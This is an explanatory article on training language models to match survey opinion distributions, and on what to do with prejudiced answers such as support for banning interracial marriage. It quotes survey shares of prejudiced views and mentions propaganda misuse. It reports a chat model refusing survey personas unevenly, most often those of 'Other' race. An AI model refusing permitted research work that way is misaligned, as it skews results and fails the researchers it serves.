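# Harmful and prejudiced views in the opinion distributions that language models are trained to match

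## Matching a population's opinions, and the prejudice the data contain

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing among them. If you ask it the same opinion question a thousand times, the shares of each answer form a distribution. Distributional alignment means making that distribution match the answers of a chosen group of people. If 54% of a country's adults would make school spending a top priority, the model should give that answer 54% of the time.

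Surveys supply the figures. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reprints a question from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, on how much priority the federal government should give to raising education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose important but not top, 8.2% chose a lower priority and 3.9% said it should not be done. None of these is the correct answer, so there is nothing to train the model towards except the shares themselves. The people whose answers count are the reference population, and their shares make up the target distribution. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the aim as

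$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the reference population. $P_M$ stands for the model's probabilities and $P_H$ for the human shares.

Researchers measure a model's opinion distribution in several ways. They can take the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word, ask it to write down percentages, or sample many free-form replies and sort them into answer categories, as in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026). These methods can give different results. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) prompted three open models to predict the opinions of particular national groups. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the answer the model itself was most likely to give. Both the percentages a model states and the answers it gives can misrepresent the population.

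Without special training, models' answers vary less than people's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. That model is long obsolete, but in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the probabilities assigned to the answer letters were still far more concentrated than the human answers. This is why there is interest in training models directly on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer.

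### Simulating people and answering them

People want such models for two rather different purposes, one of which is simulation. A researcher can use simulated respondents (a model prompted to answer as a person with given characteristics) to pilot a questionnaire before paying for real respondents, or to populate an artificial society. Jo adds that a model that had learned the spread of political views in California might predict the result of a ballot measure without a new poll. For all these uses, the model is useful to the extent that it resembles the population, including its unpleasant views.

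The other purpose is answering the public's questions, such as what a chatbot thinks about the death penalty. Santurkar and colleagues point out that any reply, even a refusal, encodes an opinion and may shape what the user believes. A chatbot could draw its replies from the national distribution of opinions, so that no single view dominates across millions of conversations. But each user would then get one randomly chosen opinion, presented as the chatbot's own. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) recommend distributional matching mainly for simulation and similar research. They ask who the target population would be for a general assistant like ChatGPT, and add that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

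Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. Much of the disagreement over prejudiced answers arises because people have different uses in mind. If one adult in ten holds a hateful view, a simulation of the population that omits the view is measurably inaccurate, but a public chatbot that expresses it at the same rate gives it to about 100,000 of every million people who ask.

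### Where the targets come from

Most of the work rests on a handful of surveys. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answer shares for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. For each question they add up the respondents' answers, counting each person with a weight that corrects for groups the pollsters reached too rarely or too often:

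$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h} w_h\, F(h,q), \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1$$

Here $F(h,q)$ is person $h$'s answer to question $q$, and $w_h$ is that person's weight. The paper leaves out refusals and compares them separately.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did something similar across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions: 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political values run since 1981. They built it as a measurement tool and made no claim about how models ought to reflect values. Researchers still regularly use both datasets. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested on 100 questions from each.

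GlobalOpinionQA also shows that a model can greatly understate or overstate a population's intolerance when it has not been trained to match that population's opinions. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model that Durmus and colleagues studied gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when they prompted it to answer as a Russian would.

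The General Social Survey has tracked American attitudes since the early 1970s and is the richest source on race. Recent rounds mix face-to-face interviews with web questionnaires. According to the survey's own guidance, apparent shifts in opinion since 2021 may partly reflect this change of method.

### What the surveys contain

Social scientists wrote many of the survey questions to measure prejudice. Durmus and colleagues give two examples from their dataset, one on whether men make better business executives than women and one on whether employers should put natives ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. The share of respondents who give the prejudiced answer to such questions is often large.

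In 1990, 63% of non-Black Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person. The figure was 30% in 2000 and 14% in 2016, according to the General Social Survey data in Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* (2017). In a separate 2017 poll on the American Trends Panel, the source of OpinionQA, 9% of US adults said that more marriage between races was bad for society. That share varies a lot with the choice of reference population. It was 5% among people under 30, 14% among those 65 and older, and 16% among those with no more than a high school diploma.

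Respondents to the World Values Survey pick, from a list of groups, any they would not like to have as neighbours. In the 2017–2022 round, 13% of Americans, 27% of Japanese, 80% of South Koreans and 89% of Nigerians picked homosexuals, according to King's College London's *Love thy neighbour?* (2023). In Japan, 30% picked immigrants or foreign workers. A model that matched Nigerian opinion exactly would reject gay neighbours in about nine out of ten answers.

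Some respondents want prejudice written into law. In 1989, the General Social Survey's *forbdmar* item asked about 500 people whether the law should forbid marriage between Black and white people. Of those who took a side, 88 said yes and 385 said no, so 19% wanted a ban. The *allowmar* item of the same year asked whether the law should *allow* such marriages, and 145 of 456 people (32%) said no. The 13-point difference probably comes more from the verb than from respondents' convictions. A target distribution therefore depends on the wording and date of the survey question, which makes the measured share of a population that holds a hateful view less certain than it looks.

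Sorensen and colleagues conceded in one sentence that distributional matching reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are, so a model will often give harmful opinions if they are common. They suggested that a "window of reasonableness" might help. They had defined this window for a different kind of model, one that presents all the reasonable answers to a question in a single reply. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Designers may then add restrictions, for instance for safety.

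This is a weak remedy for popular prejudice. Eighty per cent of a country is a significant swath on any reading, so the South Korean answer would fall within the window if agreement were the only test. Only the restriction from above can exclude it. To build the window, Sorensen and colleagues mention polling people on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support, or drawing up a list of unreasonable ones. They do not settle who should compile the list or where the probability of a removed answer should go.

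Santurkar and colleagues had given a related warning a year earlier, that closer alignment with some groups might be undesirable. Their example was "matching racist views". They asked developers to treat OpinionQA as a probe and not as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately, but Jo now uses it as training data.

### A worked example, and how to measure a mismatch

Suppose pollsters ask a country's adults what they think of marriage into a certain minority group, and 30% answer A (welcome), 25% B (accept), 20% C (indifferent), 15% D (uneasy) and 10% E (should be banned). Real surveys have asked similar questions. The General Social Survey's *marjew* item offered five answers, from strong favour to strong opposition, on a close relative marrying a Jewish person, and option E resembles the 1989 question on a legal ban.

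The excluded set is the set of answers judged too harmful for the model to give, and the excluded share is the fraction of the reference population that gives one of those answers. In this example, the excluded set contains only E, and the excluded share is 10%. Someone stricter might also want to exclude D.

Researchers score a mismatch with a divergence, a number for how far one distribution is from another. Write $P$ for the target and $Q$ for the model. The simplest measure is total variation, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

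$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios, and it has a direction:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}, \qquad KL(Q\|P) = \sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

$KL(P\|Q)$ averages over the answers people give. It is infinite if people give an answer that the model never does, because the ratio then has a zero denominator. $KL(Q\|P)$ averages over the answers the model gives, so an answer the model leaves out adds nothing to it directly, but it is infinite if the model gives an answer that people never do. Durmus and colleagues avoid these infinities by using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure related to KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

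Wasserstein distance takes account of the order of the answers. It is the least total work needed to turn $Q$ into $P$, where work means probability times the number of steps it travels along the scale. For $n$ ordered answers one step apart,

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(P_i-Q_i\big)\right|$$

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because survey answers usually run along a scale. If every human says "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is closer to the human answer than one that always says "not at all", but total variation and KL divergence would score the two models the same.

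Now take two models that never answer E. The first gives E's ten points to "uneasy", the second to "welcome".

| | Target | Ten points to D | Ten points to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A welcome | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| B accept | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| C indifferent | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D uneasy | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| E should be banned | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $KL(P\|Q)$ | | infinite | infinite |
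| $KL(Q\|P)$, natural logarithm | | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| Wasserstein, in steps | | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Total variation is the same for both models. Wasserstein distance is much lower for the model that turned would-be banners into uneasy people, while $KL(Q\|P)$ is slightly lower for the one that turned them into welcoming people. Choosing a measure therefore involves a judgement about where the missing tenth should go.

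The direction of KL matters in training too. Jo fits the model with cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)$, which equals $KL(P\|Q)$ plus a quantity that depends only on the target. The loss is lowest when $Q$ equals $P$, so training on an unaltered target drives the probability of E towards 10%, just as it drives A towards 30%. This works fairly well. Jo trained a small model, Meta's Llama-3.2 1B, on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, and the average Wasserstein distance on held-out test questions fell from 0.22 before this training to 0.13 after it. Such an average reveals little about any one answer. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can score well while giving no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose, and they recommend checking the rare answers separately.

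### Four positions on answer E

The simplest option is to reproduce the full distribution, so that the model answers E one time in ten. Training on whole survey distributions, such as those in SubPOP, a collection of subgroup survey data, does this by default. A designer can instead remove E and multiply each remaining share by 1/0.9, which gives 33.3%, 27.8%, 22.2% and 16.7%. Of all the ways to remove E, this one provably changes the distribution least, as measured by $KL(Q\|P)$. A looser option is to cap harmful answers at a fixed limit, say 2% of all the model's output. Or the model can tell the user that 10% of adults would ban such marriages, but never call for a ban in the first person.

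## The case for reproducing the whole distribution

Survey and simulation researchers have the simplest reason to keep answer E. They study what people think, and some people think the law should ban marriages into a minority group. If a simulated population includes nobody with that view, studies of discrimination that use it won't describe the real society.

A charity planning a campaign against such a ban might hope to cut support from 10% to 5%, and want to pilot its questionnaire on simulated respondents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, it would need about 430 people who had seen the campaign and 430 who had not. A simulation without answer E would show 0% support in both groups, and the charity might well conclude that the question was useless. Policy tests go wrong in the same way. Simulated landlords with no objection to minority tenants will accept them with or without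 an anti-discrimination law, so the law will appear to have no effect.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, warn that if simulated answers of any kind vary too little, researchers will plan studies that are too small. The safety training of ordinary chatbots probably makes this problem worse. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) raises the possibility that such training suppresses biases that a realistic simulation needs, and models do tend to give socially acceptable answers.

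Argyle and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea of simulating respondents by giving GPT-3 the backstories of real survey respondents and having it answer in their place. They reported high "algorithmic fidelity", and according to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), the answers matched both the human distributions and the correlations between questions. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) were much more pessimistic after simulating respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. According to Wang and colleagues, the simulated answers were accurate on average but varied too little. Amini (2025) adds in *Survey Transfer Learning* that 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a trait such as age is associated with an opinion, were far from those in the real data.

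### Training on the shares: SubPOP

Those early simulations relied on prompts alone. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on the share of respondents who chose each survey answer. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from 53 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, on topics that include Black Lives Matter, religious tolerance and racial attitudes. They left out the polls behind OpinionQA so that they could test on them. For each question they calculated the answer shares of 22 groups, defined by traits such as race, religion, income and party, which gives about 70,000 combinations of group and question. They used another 133 questions, from the 2022 General Social Survey, only for testing.

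A training example first gives the model its group, in the form of a survey question already answered (which part of the country do you live in? the South), and then puts the real question. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter. The loss is $KL(P\|Q)$, also called forward KL, averaged over questions $q$ and groups $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\Big[KL\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\Big]$$

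Here $p_H$ and $p_\theta$ are the human and model shares, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. In the marriage example, suppose the model underrates E and keeps the other four answers in proportion. The loss is 0.02 if it gives E 5% instead of 10%, 0.14 if it gives E 1%, and 0.37 if it gives E 0.1%. The loss therefore heavily penalizes a model that gives the hateful answer almost no share.

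Suh and colleagues also tried training a model only on each group's most popular answer, so minority views were never training targets. Its average Wasserstein distance from the survey responses on OpinionQA was 0.163, compared with 0.106 when the same model was trained on the full distribution of answers.

SubPOP treats "Refused" as another answer, with its own letter and share. In one example, about 1% of white respondents refused to say whether being Asian helps people get ahead, and the model should choose that answer equally often. A chatbot's refusal on safety grounds is different, and it can distort a sample badly. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, refused to answer an abortion survey for 8% to 10% of 627 simulated women in each run. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 8% of the white personas and for 75% of those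 whose race was "Other". None of the other models tested refused.

The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the smallest and largest of the four models that Suh and colleagues trained. Lower is better.

| | Llama 2 7B, OpinionQA | Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | Llama 2 7B, General Social Survey | Llama 3 70B, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
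| Best prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Human lower bound | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues estimated a human lower bound, the error expected from polling noise alone, by redrawing the respondents at random a thousand times and measuring how far each new sample lay from the original. Prompting the small model to answer as a member of a group did barely better than giving every answer an equal share. Training helped a lot, including on a survey by a different organisation, but even the large model's answers remained about three times as far from the public's as a repeat poll's would be.

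On the OpinionQA poll about race in America, the small model's distance fell from 0.179 to 0.112, which is close to its average. Suh and colleagues did not score rare or hateful answers separately, so the results don't show whether the model predicts 5%, 10% or 15% for a view held by 10% of people. They recommend the method for pilot tests and for deciding which groups to over-sample, but not for replacing respondents.

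*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates simulators by the number of real respondents they are worth. On questions that pollsters had asked only once, the best simulator was worth 28 people. If 10% of the public hold a view, a real poll of 28 people would estimate that share with a standard error of nearly six percentage points. If simulators are about that precise on single answers, they can't yet reliably distinguish a country where 5% want a ban from one where 15% do.

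### Do uncensored models make better respondents?

*Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) is the study that most directly supports leaving the prejudice in. The researchers gave models the demographic details of real people from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey and had the models predict each person's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. They sampled 384 people from each of eight religious groups and 384 from each of nine world regions. They then compared Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with uncensored "Dolphin" versions of the same models.

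The uncensored Llama 3 was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the original, and the uncensored Llama 3.1 was nearly 2 points more accurate. Some of the largest gains were for groups on which the original model was least accurate. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 59.4% for people in Southeast Asia and from 53% to 59% for Buddhists, but only from 67.1% to 69.3% for Europeans. Sinacola and colleagues conclude that uncensored versions consistently outperform censored ones.

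However, on a general sample, the original Mistral 7B was right 63% of the time and its Dolphin version 53%. This difference was larger than in either Llama pair, and in the opposite direction. The comparison may have favoured the original, because Sinacola and colleagues had chosen their prompt and settings by testing on it. Even so, with two small gains and one large loss, their results don't show a consistent advantage.

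Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this purpose. Suppose 10% of people want a ban and their demographics don't help predict who they are. A model that always predicts "no ban" is right 90% of the time. A model that answers "ban" for a random 10% of people reproduces the distribution exactly but is right only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Scoring by accuracy can therefore reward a model for leaving out the prejudiced minority.

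In practice, too, a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three current models predict how 340 Americans felt about vaccines. When they rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions about federal oversight of vaccine safety agreed better with individuals' answers, but the overall distribution of its predictions moved further from the real one.

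The gains are also hard to credit to the missing censorship because the Dolphin models differ from the originals in much more than their willingness to say offensive things. Eric Hartford, who made them, trained them on his own collection of instructions. A fair test would be to train one model twice, with and without the safety examples, and score both versions on questions where safety training might matter, whereas Sinacola and colleagues average over all 30 questions.

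Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer uncensored models. The closest study from 2026 is *Emulate or Estimate?*, which compares three base models (trained only to continue text) with versions their developers had post-trained as assistants. When the models answered in free text as members of the public, the average Wasserstein distances were 0.42 to 0.46 for the base models and 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained ones. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.58. This is better evidence than Sinacola's because it measures whole distributions, but all 59 questions were about economics, and post-training changes many things besides what a model refuses to say.

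*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of alignment. Most of its comparisons were between two instruction-trained models, only one of which also had preference training, in which developers reward the replies that human or AI judges prefer. The models with preference training generally gave less varied answers. However, the tasks involved matching words to colours and judging which animals or politicians were alike, and the models were small and are now old.

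A result from Suh and colleagues weakens the case for starting from an uncensored model. When they only prompted Llama 2's chat version, it did very badly on OpinionQA, with a distance of 0.308, because it tended to put most of its probability on a single answer letter. After training on SubPOP, it reached 0.109, almost level with the base model's 0.106. It still lagged on the General Social Survey, at 0.148 against 0.121. Survey training can apparently remove most of the chat version's disadvantage, at least for this one model.

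Evidence from questions about race is thin. Amini had a language model predict answers to questions about racial resentment, and it was right 62% of the time. Small neural networks trained on earlier surveys scored 76% to 83% on two such questions in Amini's tables, although the text gives a figure of over 90%. Amini suspects that safeguards interfere with the language model's predictions. However, the model's main error was predicting "agree" too often. Agreeing is the resentful answer to one of the two questions (that Black Americans should work their way up without special favours) and the sympathetic answer to the other (that slavery and discrimination have held them back), so the error could mean that the model predicts either too little prejudice or too much.

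### Prejudice pinned on the wrong people

A model may produce the right share of prejudiced answers but attribute them to the wrong groups. Suppose a population is half conservative and half liberal, and 40% of the conservatives and 20% of the liberals think women belong at home, which makes 30% overall. If 60% of the conservatives and none of the liberals think so in a simulation, the total is still 30%, and any measure of divergence between the two overall distributions is zero. But a campaign based on the simulation would ignore liberals, who are a third of the people with this view.

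Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measure this distortion with a statistic called eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

In the imaginary population, politics explains about 5% of the variation among real people and 43% in the simulation. Chen and colleagues define a stereotyping index as the model's figure minus the human figure.

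One study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. One question asked whether it is better for everyone if the man has the career and the woman looks after the home and family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was 1.5% for humans and as high as 67% for the models. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones and often worse.

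Chen and colleagues also examined how this would affect someone choosing an audience. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the typical gap between groups by a factor of 2.3 and picked the wrong group as having the most extreme views in half the cases. On the World Values Survey, it picked the wrong group in 72% of cases. An anti-prejudice campaign that relied on these results could target the wrong people. The errors are also unfair to the groups, since a simulation that portrays nearly all conservatives as sexist spreads a prejudice about conservatives.

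Earlier models had the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites 2024 work in which answers from GPT-3.5 inflated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold. Current models err in both directions. In the 2022 General Social Survey data that Huang and Lee used, 4% of people disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34%, and its errors were much larger for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree.

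Defenders of full reproduction can answer that all this counts against prompting chatbots, not against training on survey data. Chen and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuned models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the post-trained models doubled the real differences between groups, but the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. After training on SubPOP, Llama 2 7B roughly reproduced the human tendency for people with similar schooling to hold similar views, even for levels of education missing from its training data. The caricature may therefore be largely a product of post-training, and training on real survey shares may reduce it.

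The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed, however. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small samples from an experiment in which 929 Americans played attackers choosing between two defended targets. Fine-tuning on as few as 30 people's answers cut the distance between the model's distribution and the human one by at least half, but none of the fine-tuned models reliably reproduced the regression coefficients of the original study. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar work on the World Values Survey, where neither prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers. This is a serious gap for someone who studies discrimination, because who holds a prejudice and what else they believe often matter more than how many people hold it.

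### The safety objection and restricted access

A model that can answer as any group would also makes it easy to produce hateful text in that group's voice. A propagandist could have it write thousands of comments that seem to come from ordinary people, or test slogans on simulated bigots before using them on real ones. Training a model to give such answers might also change how it behaves in other contexts.

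The usual reply is to restrict access. A university or company could keep the faithful model on its own servers, admit researchers with an approved project, log their queries and give the public a different model. This fits the argument for full reproduction quite well, since that argument is based on research uses and has little bearing on what a public chatbot should tell people. SubPOP's format reduces the risk further, because a researcher can read the probabilities of the answer letters without having the model write any hateful prose, though this doesn't help those who want simulated interviews or conversations.

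Some researchers could avoid the risk by not using a language model. Sinacola and colleagues also tested random forests, a standard statistical method that predicts answers and cannot write text. When trained on 1% of the survey data, the random forests were right 71.6% of the time, about as often as the best language models in the study. With 95% of the data, they reached 74.9%. But a random forest must be trained on real answers to the question it predicts, so it can't be used for questions that nobody has asked yet, which is where language models are most useful.

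No released opinion model appears to have restrictions of this kind. People who want the SubPOP data must share their contact details and accept terms of use, the first of which is to credit the data's owner, but these requirements don't amount to vetting how they plan to use it. The training code is public, and anyone can download the Dolphin models. Restricting access to a trained model would therefore achieve little, because others could train their own. Even a random quarter of the SubPOP data gave three of the models 72% to 78% of the improvement they got from all of it.

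However, as *Emulate or Estimate?* notes, the developers of the most capable models do not release the base versions, so outside researchers can't check whether these would make better respondents than the assistants built from them. For these models, a restricted-access scheme would give researchers more access than they have now.

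## The case for removing harmful answers and rescaling the rest

Restricting access doesn't help with a chatbot that anyone can use. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) ask whether companies can offer models that match a population's opinions "while maintaining safety constraints". The most direct way is to truncate the distribution, setting the probability of every excluded answer to zero, and then rescale the remaining probabilities.

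The argument for removing harmful answers is that a public model should never call for a ban on marriages into a minority, however many people want one. In the marriage example, twice as many people welcome such marriages as feel uneasy about them, and a developer who objects only to answer E has no reason to change that ratio. Multiplying every remaining share by the same number is the only way to preserve all the ratios. It also provides a rule for where the probability of a removed answer should go, which the "window of reasonableness" in Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 position paper lacked.

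### Why rescaling is the smallest change

The mathematics comes from research on controlling what models write, usually to stop insults or false statements. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) look for a "minimal targeted update", the distribution closest to the original that avoids all unwanted outputs.

Let $p$ be the original distribution, $H$ the excluded set and $h$ the excluded share. The candidates are all the distributions $q$ that give $H$ no probability. $KL(p\|q)$ is infinite for every one of them, so it can't tell them apart, and Zhang and colleagues therefore use $KL(q\|p)$. Now write $r$ for the rescaled distribution:

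$$r(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-h} \quad \text{for every } y \text{ outside } H$$

Since $p(y) = (1-h)\,r(y)$ for these answers,

$$KL(q\|p) = \sum_{y \notin H} q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{(1-h)\,r(y)} = KL(q\|r) - \ln(1-h)$$

The term $-\ln(1-h)$ is the same for every candidate, and $KL(q\|r)$ is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $r$. Rescaling is therefore the single best choice, with a divergence of $-\ln(1-h)$. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *ThinkSafe* for a model whose unsafe replies have been filtered out. The result is a special case of a theorem in Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman's *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), which also covers limits on how often something may appear.

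In the marriage example, removing E and rescaling the rest gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Giving all ten points to "welcome" gives a slightly larger divergence of 0.115 nats.

Drawing answers from the original distribution and discarding the harmful ones gives the same distribution as rescaling. If harmful answers have total probability $h$, it takes $1/(1-h)$ draws on average to get a permitted answer. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that the natural logarithm of this number is the KL divergence of the rescaled distribution from the original, in nats.

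| Excluded share | Remaining shares multiplied by (also the average number of draws) | Cost in nats | A view held by 15% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.105 | 16.7% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.357 | 21.4% |
| 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 37.5% |

About 60% of non-Black Americans opposed a relative's marriage to a Black person in 1990, so removing harmful answers could well mean removing 60% of all answers. Once the rest are rescaled, any remaining view that more than a fifth of people hold becomes the majority view in the model's output.

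Lee and colleagues give another way to measure the damage. If each answer has a score between 0 and 1, rescaling can't move the average score by more than $h$, the share of answers removed. Suppose the marriage answers are scored in even steps from 1 for "welcome" to 0 for "should be banned". Removing E then raises the average from 0.625 to 0.694, within the limit of 0.1. When $h$ is 60%, the limit is too loose to be reassuring. Rescaling is still the smallest possible change by this measure, but that change is now large. And if a question has only two answers and one is excluded, the model gives the other every time, whether 13% or 89% of the population chose the excluded answer.

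"Smallest" also depends on the measure. Total variation is the same wherever the ten points go, but Wasserstein distance is smaller when they all go to "uneasy" (0.10 steps) than when the remaining answers are rescaled (0.28 steps). A better argument for rescaling is probably that the result is easy to interpret, because it shows how the 90% of people who did not choose E answered. It does not predict what the other 10% would have said if E had not been an option. Most of them would presumably have picked "uneasy".

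Another advantage of rescaling, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the order of removals doesn't affect the result. If a stricter developer later removes "uneasy" as well, the remaining shares become 40%, 33.3% and 26.7%, as if both answers had been removed at the start. Developers can therefore exclude more answers later without going back to the original survey.

### Where to make the cut

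Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separate defining a target distribution from getting a model to produce it. Rescaling only defines the target. To produce the rescaled distribution, a developer can edit the survey figures before training, filter the training text, or reject harmful answers as the model generates them.

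Editing the survey figures takes almost no computing, just one division for each share, but someone must first mark every answer option as permitted or excluded. SubPOP's 3,229 training questions have at most ten options each, so there are at most about 32,000 to mark. At ten seconds each, that would take no more than 90 hours, and the same marks apply to all 22 demographic groups. The person marking the options has to read the questions too, because the harmful answer is "yes" to forbidding interracial marriage but "no" to allowing it.

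*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* includes a small list of answer options labelled as socially desirable, undesirable or safe. It would make a poor exclusion list, which has to be much narrower than a list of answers people might be embarrassed to give. One "undesirable" answer is that the government should spend less on helping people pay for health insurance. On every question where the labels had a direction, the desirable end was also the more left-leaning one.

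Training on edited targets also leaves some leakage, meaning that the model still gives some probability to the excluded answers. Kim and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning never brings the probability of any output to exactly zero. Editing a multiple-choice target also doesn't guarantee much about what the model will write when someone asks for its opinion in a full sentence.

For free text, the developer needs a classifier, a program that judges whether a passage is harmful. Lee and colleagues had models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family write their own training data, then trained the models on the examples that a safety classifier accepted. They also told the models to refuse harmful requests, because otherwise few of the replies would have been acceptable. The smallest model's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 68% to 40%, which is a real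 improvement but still far from zero. These results might not carry over to prejudiced survey answers, which are a different problem from compliance with harmful requests.

A developer can also intervene earlier by filtering the text from which the model first learns language. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), even the most thorough filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But *DETER* (2026) reports that a filter for medical text, set to balance missed documents against false alarms, would have left 15% of the medical documents in place. Filtering whole documents is also a crude way to approximate the rescaled distribution, because a document that contains a hateful opinion usually contains other material, which is removed too.

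Rejecting outputs is the only one of these methods that can reach the rescaled distribution exactly, provided the classifier makes no mistakes. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared it with filtering the training data by measuring how often a model produced at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts without a prompt. The rate was 16% for the ordinary model, 4% for a model trained without the 78% of documents that the filter removed, and 1% for the ordinary model when it had up to four tries to produce a passage that a classifier accepted. If anything, the comparison favoured filtering the training data, because the same tool filtered the data and scored the results. Both methods did much worse when the prompt was toxic, with rates of 41% and 31%.

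The drawback is that the classifier has to run on every answer, and the model has to replace the ones it excludes. The extra computation is manageable for most opinion questions. If a tenth of answers are excluded, the model writes about 11% more text. Kim and colleagues worked on much harder cases, such as requiring a passage to contain the word "amazing", which only one in 435 did. They first trained the model to come close to the target, which raised the acceptance rate to about 42%, and then rejected the failures. If 89% of a population gives the excluded answer, the model would need about nine draws for each permitted answer, and combining training with rejection might help there too.

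The need for speed also limits which classifier a company can use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a report from a meeting on open AI systems, suggests a small classifier for live traffic and a slower, more capable one for cleaning training data. If the live classifier misses one in twenty E answers, E will still make up about 0.6% of the output. Anyone who can download the model can also run it without the classifier.

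In multiple-choice questions, a developer can remove a harmful answer without a classifier by setting the probability of its letter, say E, to zero and rescaling the probabilities of the other letters. This seems the best option for a survey simulator, since it is exact, takes almost no computation and doesn't change the trained model. In longer text, doing this word by word gives a different distribution from removing whole harmful answers and rescaling the rest.

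### Leaving a visible gap

The model could decline to answer one time in ten instead of redistributing E's 10% among the other answers. The published shares would then be 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, with 10% marked "declines to answer". All four figures are true, and readers can see that something is missing.

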